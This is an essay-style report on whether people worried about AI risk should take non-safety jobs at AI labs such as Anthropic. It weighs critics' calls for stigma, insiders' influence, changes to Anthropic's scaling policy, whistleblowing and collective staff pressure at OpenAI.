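Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, goes further than Carlsmith. He argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that for many people a company like Anthropic is the best place from which to steer AI in a good direction, and he listed 39 projects he would be excited to see, some of them non-technical. His wife is Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial stake in its success, which Wiblin disclosed. His argument isn't wrong because of that, but it does little to reassure anyone who distrusts counterfactuals from interested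 parties. In another LessWrong thread, a critic answered the question of whether the world would be better without Anthropic by saying that the company probably improves the short term but also makes it shorter, "which is way worse".

Drake Thomas joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the main stage of training new models, in October 2024, and offered to talk with people considering capabilities work there. In reply, Greenblatt guessed that such work is good for the world on balance. He thinks the benefits of a stronger Anthropic, the experience gained and the influence inside the company outweigh the harm of speeding up other developers. But he thinks a mostly altruistic person should do this work only if she has an unusually large comparative advantage at it, perhaps in the top 10% or 20% among people with similar motives. He thinks the rest of that group should find something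 better to do, such as safety research.

Thomas replied that this work has such large effects that knowing they are positive is often enough to put the job ahead of many alternatives. Greenblatt doubted that it would beat the best few alternatives someone could find after several days of thinking and asking around. As a practical check, Raemon proposed having at least three plans you really believe in, including one quite different from what you do now. Thomas admitted to having explored much less since accepting the offer and to probably falling short of Raemon's standard.

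The exchange concerned a model-training job, where one person's skill can make a large difference. Sales and IT jobs are harder to justify by the same test. Few people can claim to be far better suited than other altruists to selling Claude subscriptions, and the experience is less useful for later safety work. So even if Anthropic does good, most people worried about AI should turn most of these jobs down. The critics advise nearly the same thing, but they also accuse those who accept of doing wrong.

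The answer is different for people who will work on AI capabilities regardless. Their alternative is a job at a rival lab, so they are only choosing which company to strengthen. One writer who regrets having been too critical of Anthropic asks such people to go there, with Google DeepMind as second choice.

### Shaming the people who accept

Elmore wants these jobs to carry a stigma. Her one-word verdict on Carlsmith was "Sellout". She thought this was mild, and told Shapira she hadn't expected the fuss it caused. She could not stand people congratulating him. As she saw it, he had listed every reason against joining, joined anyway, and treated the list as if it made the decision acceptable. She also thinks hiring someone so well liked reassured Anthropic's other employees that they were right to be there.

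In the same interview, she defended a thought experiment in which the world stops AI development in time and then puts the people who built it on trial. She said she had written it for employees who can still leave. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, instead preferred to make the work illegal from now on and saw little use in punishing people retroactively.

By then Elmore had given up on the EA Forum. In a farewell post, she called herself a hypocrite for telling people they could not change AI companies from within while she was trying to change effective altruism from within. She wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who works for an AI lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them, though lab employees could always contact her to "spill dirt" or get help leaving. She said she would "write off" the forum's readers and turn to the public.

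Some of those readers were donors to her cause. One had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and told her that writing off people like them was a bad idea. Another donor agreed that effective altruists who work on AI development are raising the risk and should stop, but thought it unfair to describe the whole movement that way. A third commenter leaned against her view but said she might be right, and blamed social conformity for the lack of louder opposition to lab jobs.

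That third comment points to the best argument for stigma. If people take these jobs partly because their friends approve, withdrawing that approval can coordinate refusals without a formal agreement. It can work on some people. The journalist who interviewed Elmore for *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but wondered after reading Elmore's remark whether that sympathy was too forgiving.

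But stigma only affects people who care what the critics think of them, and most of the labs' recruits do not. Commenters had already made this point to the EA Forum user agrippa in *agrippa's shortform*. One warned that the safety community is much smaller than the capabilities community, so ostracising all but the most reckless researchers might turn people away from alignment work. Stigma also risks punishing candour. The writer who now recommends Anthropic over its rivals argues that if people are attacked for holding true beliefs and acting inconsistently with them, they may respond by giving up the beliefs. Elmore was angry with Carlsmith largely because he had described the danger in public, and an engineer who joined without mentioning extinction would have escaped that anger.

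Elmore also called Matthew Barnett a "sellout and traitor" when he co-founded Mechanize, an AI startup. Barnett had for years argued publicly against slowing AI down, so he does not seem to have betrayed his principles. Neel Nanda called the remark unreasonable, while another commenter said she had only voiced what many people felt.

Her approach makes more sense as politics than as a way of keeping jobs at Anthropic unfilled. She has moved to Washington to try to influence elected officials, and for that she may need effective altruists' donations but not their goodwill. Ellen's boycott would need their goodwill, because it would have to start among the people she has given up on.

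## Can an employee outside the safety team make a lab safer?

Someone who accepts that her job at a lab would do some harm may still hope to make up for it once she is there. People who defend such jobs describe five ways she could do this. Most of them suit an engineer or product manager better than a salesperson:

| Route | Engineer or product manager | Salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading colleagues | Yes, including people who build the models | Mostly other sales staff |
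| Shaping decisions | Some say over features, testing and launches | Some say over which customers to accept |
| Raising an alarm | Yes, about her own projects | About customers' misuse, rarely about unreleased models |
| Gaining career capital | Technical skills, some useful in safety work | Money and contacts |
| Being in place when a crisis comes | Yes, and hard to replace quickly | As one of many |

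Much of this case comes from two commenters on Ellen's 2024 post. One, on LessWrong, thought a worried engineer might achieve more than a safety researcher, because colleagues expect safety specialists to worry and can discount their concerns more easily. The engineer may also see projects that the company keeps from its safety staff. The other, on the EA Forum, defended safety researchers, even those with little power, for reasons that would mostly apply to other staff too: they can keep track of what the lab is doing, eat lunch with the people who build the models, leave a paper trail of their concerns, and be there if the internal politics change.

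The point about engineers is a good one, but colleagues listen most to the engineers whose work they respect. Those engineers also do the most to speed up AI, and so do the most harm. Salespeople do less harm, but few researchers will seek their views on training models.

### Who changes whom?

Elmore thinks a company influences its employees more than they influence it, and that they absorb the values of the place where they spend most of their days. In an early 2025 EA Forum discussion, she asked how taking a job at a lab could be the right altruistic move if employees never tell outsiders what they learn and don't change what the company does.

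She argued that this also affects people who never join, because attachment to "our player" Anthropic keeps many effective altruists from supporting PauseAI. She also complained about the lack of scrutiny. When a commenter pointed to a critical post about Anthropic, she replied that the "maybe" in its title was evidence of the problem. The movement does still examine the company to some extent. Late in 2025 Mikhail Samin published a much harsher post on the same forum, calling Anthropic untrustworthy and asking its staff to consider stopping capabilities work.

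Elmore's view comes partly from earlier work on wild animal welfare. She had studied whether sympathetic people could take jobs at agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency and wait for a chance to help animals. After doing some interviews and looking at historical cases, she decided it was a bad idea, because recruits were likely to adopt the agency's outlook before their chance came, and even fairly senior officials often had almost no discretion. For the labs, she "generously" predicted one successful insider for every ten researchers who joined.

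A commenter replied that many effective altruists had taken well-paid jobs to donate, and guessed that far more than 10% of them had kept their values. The commenter had no data, and conceded that a finance company's aims are merely different from an altruist's, while a lab's plans may be directly opposed to them. As a precaution, recruits could ask friends to watch them for signs of change and step in. Elmore didn't think a small community of nonprofits and individuals could hold its own against some of the most valuable companies in the world.

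Neither of them had counted how many employees stay worried, but some clearly do. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Elmore could still answer that Hubinger works there, and that a company can tolerate any number of worried employees as long as they keep working.

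Mowshowitz expects a deeper change. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he was very sceptical of career capital as a reason to join anything. He said that people with real skills can build things and get into the right places without a famous employer, and that his own career capital came by accident. He also said that spending years building a reputation warps a person's mind, and called it "completely unrealistic" to expect to leave after three years as the same person. He allowed that some of this might not apply to a company as new as OpenAI.

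Rogero's 2025 post for software engineers also objects that anyone a lab would hire for machine-learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere, and that the labs offer little mentorship. That seems right for researchers. A product engineer may learn things about running large systems that few other employers could teach, but a salesperson mostly learns to sell. Her main gain is money, and since Anthropic went public in November 2026, any shares she holds also give her a reason not to damage the company.

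Rogero also argues that labs bring newcomers round to their own views. An employee who wanted to steer a lab from the inside would have to get an influential job in an organisation already committed to speed, avoid being won over, push against its economic incentives, and withstand the backlash long enough to make a difference. Many of the people at OpenAI who cared most about safety had left. "It seems clear to me that this game was already played," he writes, "and the incentives won."

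Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of training, gave an example of such pressure while defending the company in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*. He recalled that his team lacked the capacity for a critical research project before the launch of Claude 3 Opus, so he asked Ethan Perez, one of the safety leads, for help. Perez and most of his team started on it during a company retreat and worked on it for the next two weeks.

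Joseph found this reassuring because it showed that the safety team also thought it critical to stay at the frontier. But safety researchers also dropped their work to help ship a product. Ellen had worried about this, but her only evidence was a rumour about Google. Here an Anthropic founder confirms that it happened at his own company.

Joseph's advice to applicants is better than his anecdote. He suggests that people considering capabilities work ask the company's staff, "How does your work on capabilities lead to a better outcome?" and put the same question to safety researchers inside and outside the company. He also suggests that they look at the company's track record and governance, and judge whether it will still be following the staff's plan in five years.

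### Anthropic's record on its own policy

Joseph's test applies most obviously to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development and release of stronger models to safeguards. Joseph liked the policy because it gave product staff a reason to care about safety. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, the company could not sell it. Someone on a safety team asked him almost every week when that point would come. He admitted that a lot depended on people interpreting the policy in good faith, and thought whistleblower protections would be one check on this.

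Samin describes three changes that weakened the policy:

- The 2023 version committed Anthropic to manage its finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Later versions left this out, and the changelog did not mention it.
- The 2023 version also promised that Anthropic would define the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below. Anthropic dropped this in October 2024 and acknowledged it only in the changelog of the following version, which gave the wrong date for the change.
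- In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed the security standard that the model was about to trigger. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with any access to the systems that process a model's weights (its parameters).

According to Samin, the only person to point out the second change in public was a LessWrong commenter with no connection to Anthropic. Everyone at the company could have compared the two versions. Some of them may have objected privately, but that wouldn't have warned anyone outside the company. Samin's anonymous sources also told him that the policy's exact wording hardly mattered to the leaders' decisions. If that is right, even an employee who knew the wording well could have done little to hold the leaders to it.

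Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own procedures, which centre on a published safety roadmap and risk reports, with some external review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed the extra transparency but noted that the policy still relies largely on self-reporting. Its researchers feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow.

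Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has the same structure. Staff who want to question their leaders can now draw on more published material but fewer fixed promises, which makes Joseph's five-year question harder to answer confidently.

### Blowing the whistle

In February 2024, Ellen asked why no insiders had blown the whistle if they were a safeguard. "If not now, when?" he wrote. A LessWrong commenter answered that the models at the time were not dangerous enough, and that there was nothing to reveal, since everyone knew the labs were trying to build AGI. The commenter said whistleblowers would risk their jobs and their freedom once a company was really close to endangering everyone.

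Ellen wanted a much bigger safety margin, because by then the companies would be too powerful to restrain. He listed things staff could already expose, including copyrighted or illegal training data, the treatment of gig workers, and unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, schools and war. Courts and regulators could then restrict the companies on those grounds, whatever they thought about extinction.

His list is the best argument for whistleblowing by non-safety staff, though he didn't present it as one. A salesperson is more likely than an alignment researcher to know that a hospital is misusing a model, and an engineer who assembles training data knows what is in it.

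With catastrophic risks, however, Rogero expects labs to reserve their most sensitive information for senior researchers, so a new employee is unlikely to see more than worried people who already work there. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because even if the law prevents dismissal, the company can move them away from sensitive work. There may also never be a single piece of evidence that outsiders would find conclusive, so people may wait until it is too late. Elmore granted that leaking secrets might be the best reason to work at a lab, but only for people willing to break their confidentiality agreements.

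Two episodes in 2024 suggest that publicity works better than private objections. OpenAI withdrew its threatening exit agreements in May, after the press exposed them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, had refused to sign one although he expected to lose his shares. Anthropic had used similar agreements, which also banned signers from disclosing that the agreements existed. Samin reports that at least one employee tried to resist and that the company refused to give way. Anthropic acknowledged the practice only in July, after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described it publicly. Neel Nanda, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, then confirmed that his agreement had included the ban. Kokotajlo, Habryka and Nanda are the people known to have influenced these outcomes, and Habryka worked at neither company.

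The safety researchers who left OpenAI that spring achieved less inside the company. The clearest result of their departures was that 80,000 Hours advertised fewer OpenAI jobs.

Coxon had a much larger audience in 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, recount that public attention to AI risk surged after his post of 9 September, and that chief executives of frontier companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. Others had resigned with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that this case was different because important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. This is decent evidence that it helps to have worried people inside a lab, at least if they are senior enough for reporters to quote.

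On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nearly twelve weeks had passed by then, and the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon and his former colleagues helped change Amodei's mind.

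### When staff push back together

Ordinary employees have more power as a group. Samin thinks internal pressure was the only reason Anthropic behaved better than its rivals over SB 1047, the California safety bill. At first its leaders told staff that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible and that they should push only for federal legislation. Staff eventually objected, and Anthropic then softened its opposition, though Samin says its leaders kept trying to weaken or kill the bill. He relies on anonymous sources and doesn't say which teams objected.

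A commenter on Samin's post thought it had sometimes been good that staff hadn't put much pressure on Anthropic's leaders, because AI safety people often hold strong but somewhat arbitrary views about what would be terrible. The commenter's example was the company's decision to push the frontier of capabilities, which they thought was probably good for the world and which staff might have prevented. They also thought the leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour on this. Another commenter replied that people who give their working lives to a company have a duty to find out whether it is doing harm, and to object if its leaders lobby against regulation.

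Staff pressure can work against caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, the only body with the power to dismiss the chief executive, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised a job to anyone who did. Fortune (2023) reported that this threat ended the attempt to remove Altman. Although people still argue about the board's motives, this is the clearest case of non-safety staff reversing a decision at a lab, since they must have made up most of those threatening to leave.

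In 2026 OpenAI employees put pressure on their leaders in the other direction. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on US elections). At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's links with the super PAC, according to an employee cited in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. The post meant less than it seemed to, because one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

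Seven employees also gave more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. That is less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had given. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that by the autumn Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) draws on internal messages and credits the employees for this.

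This is the best recent example of staff changing a decision, and it deprived candidates backed by the critics' opponents of considerable help. But the decision concerned a political donation, which Brockman could give up without delaying a model or losing a customer. It is also unclear how much non-safety staff contributed. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) describes the seven donors as researchers who study AI's risks.

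A petition called Pacing the Frontier probably reached further into the company. It popularised the term "pacing", which Jasmine Wang, a safety employee at OpenAI, had coined. It was signed by 394 OpenAI employees, a large number for safety teams alone, so some of them probably had other jobs. A salesperson can sign a petition as easily as a researcher can, and broad support makes it harder for managers to dismiss a concern as one team's preoccupation.

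Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press. Korbak and Balesni write that dealing with outside safety organisations was part of their work and that they tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Wang writes that she accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, which she could access for recruiting, and reported it within minutes.

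Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. But Korbak and colleagues warn that the people still at OpenAI no longer know what is allowed and are becoming afraid to speak. Their jobs at least required them to discuss risks with outsiders. A product engineer who did the same would find it harder to argue that she was only doing her job.
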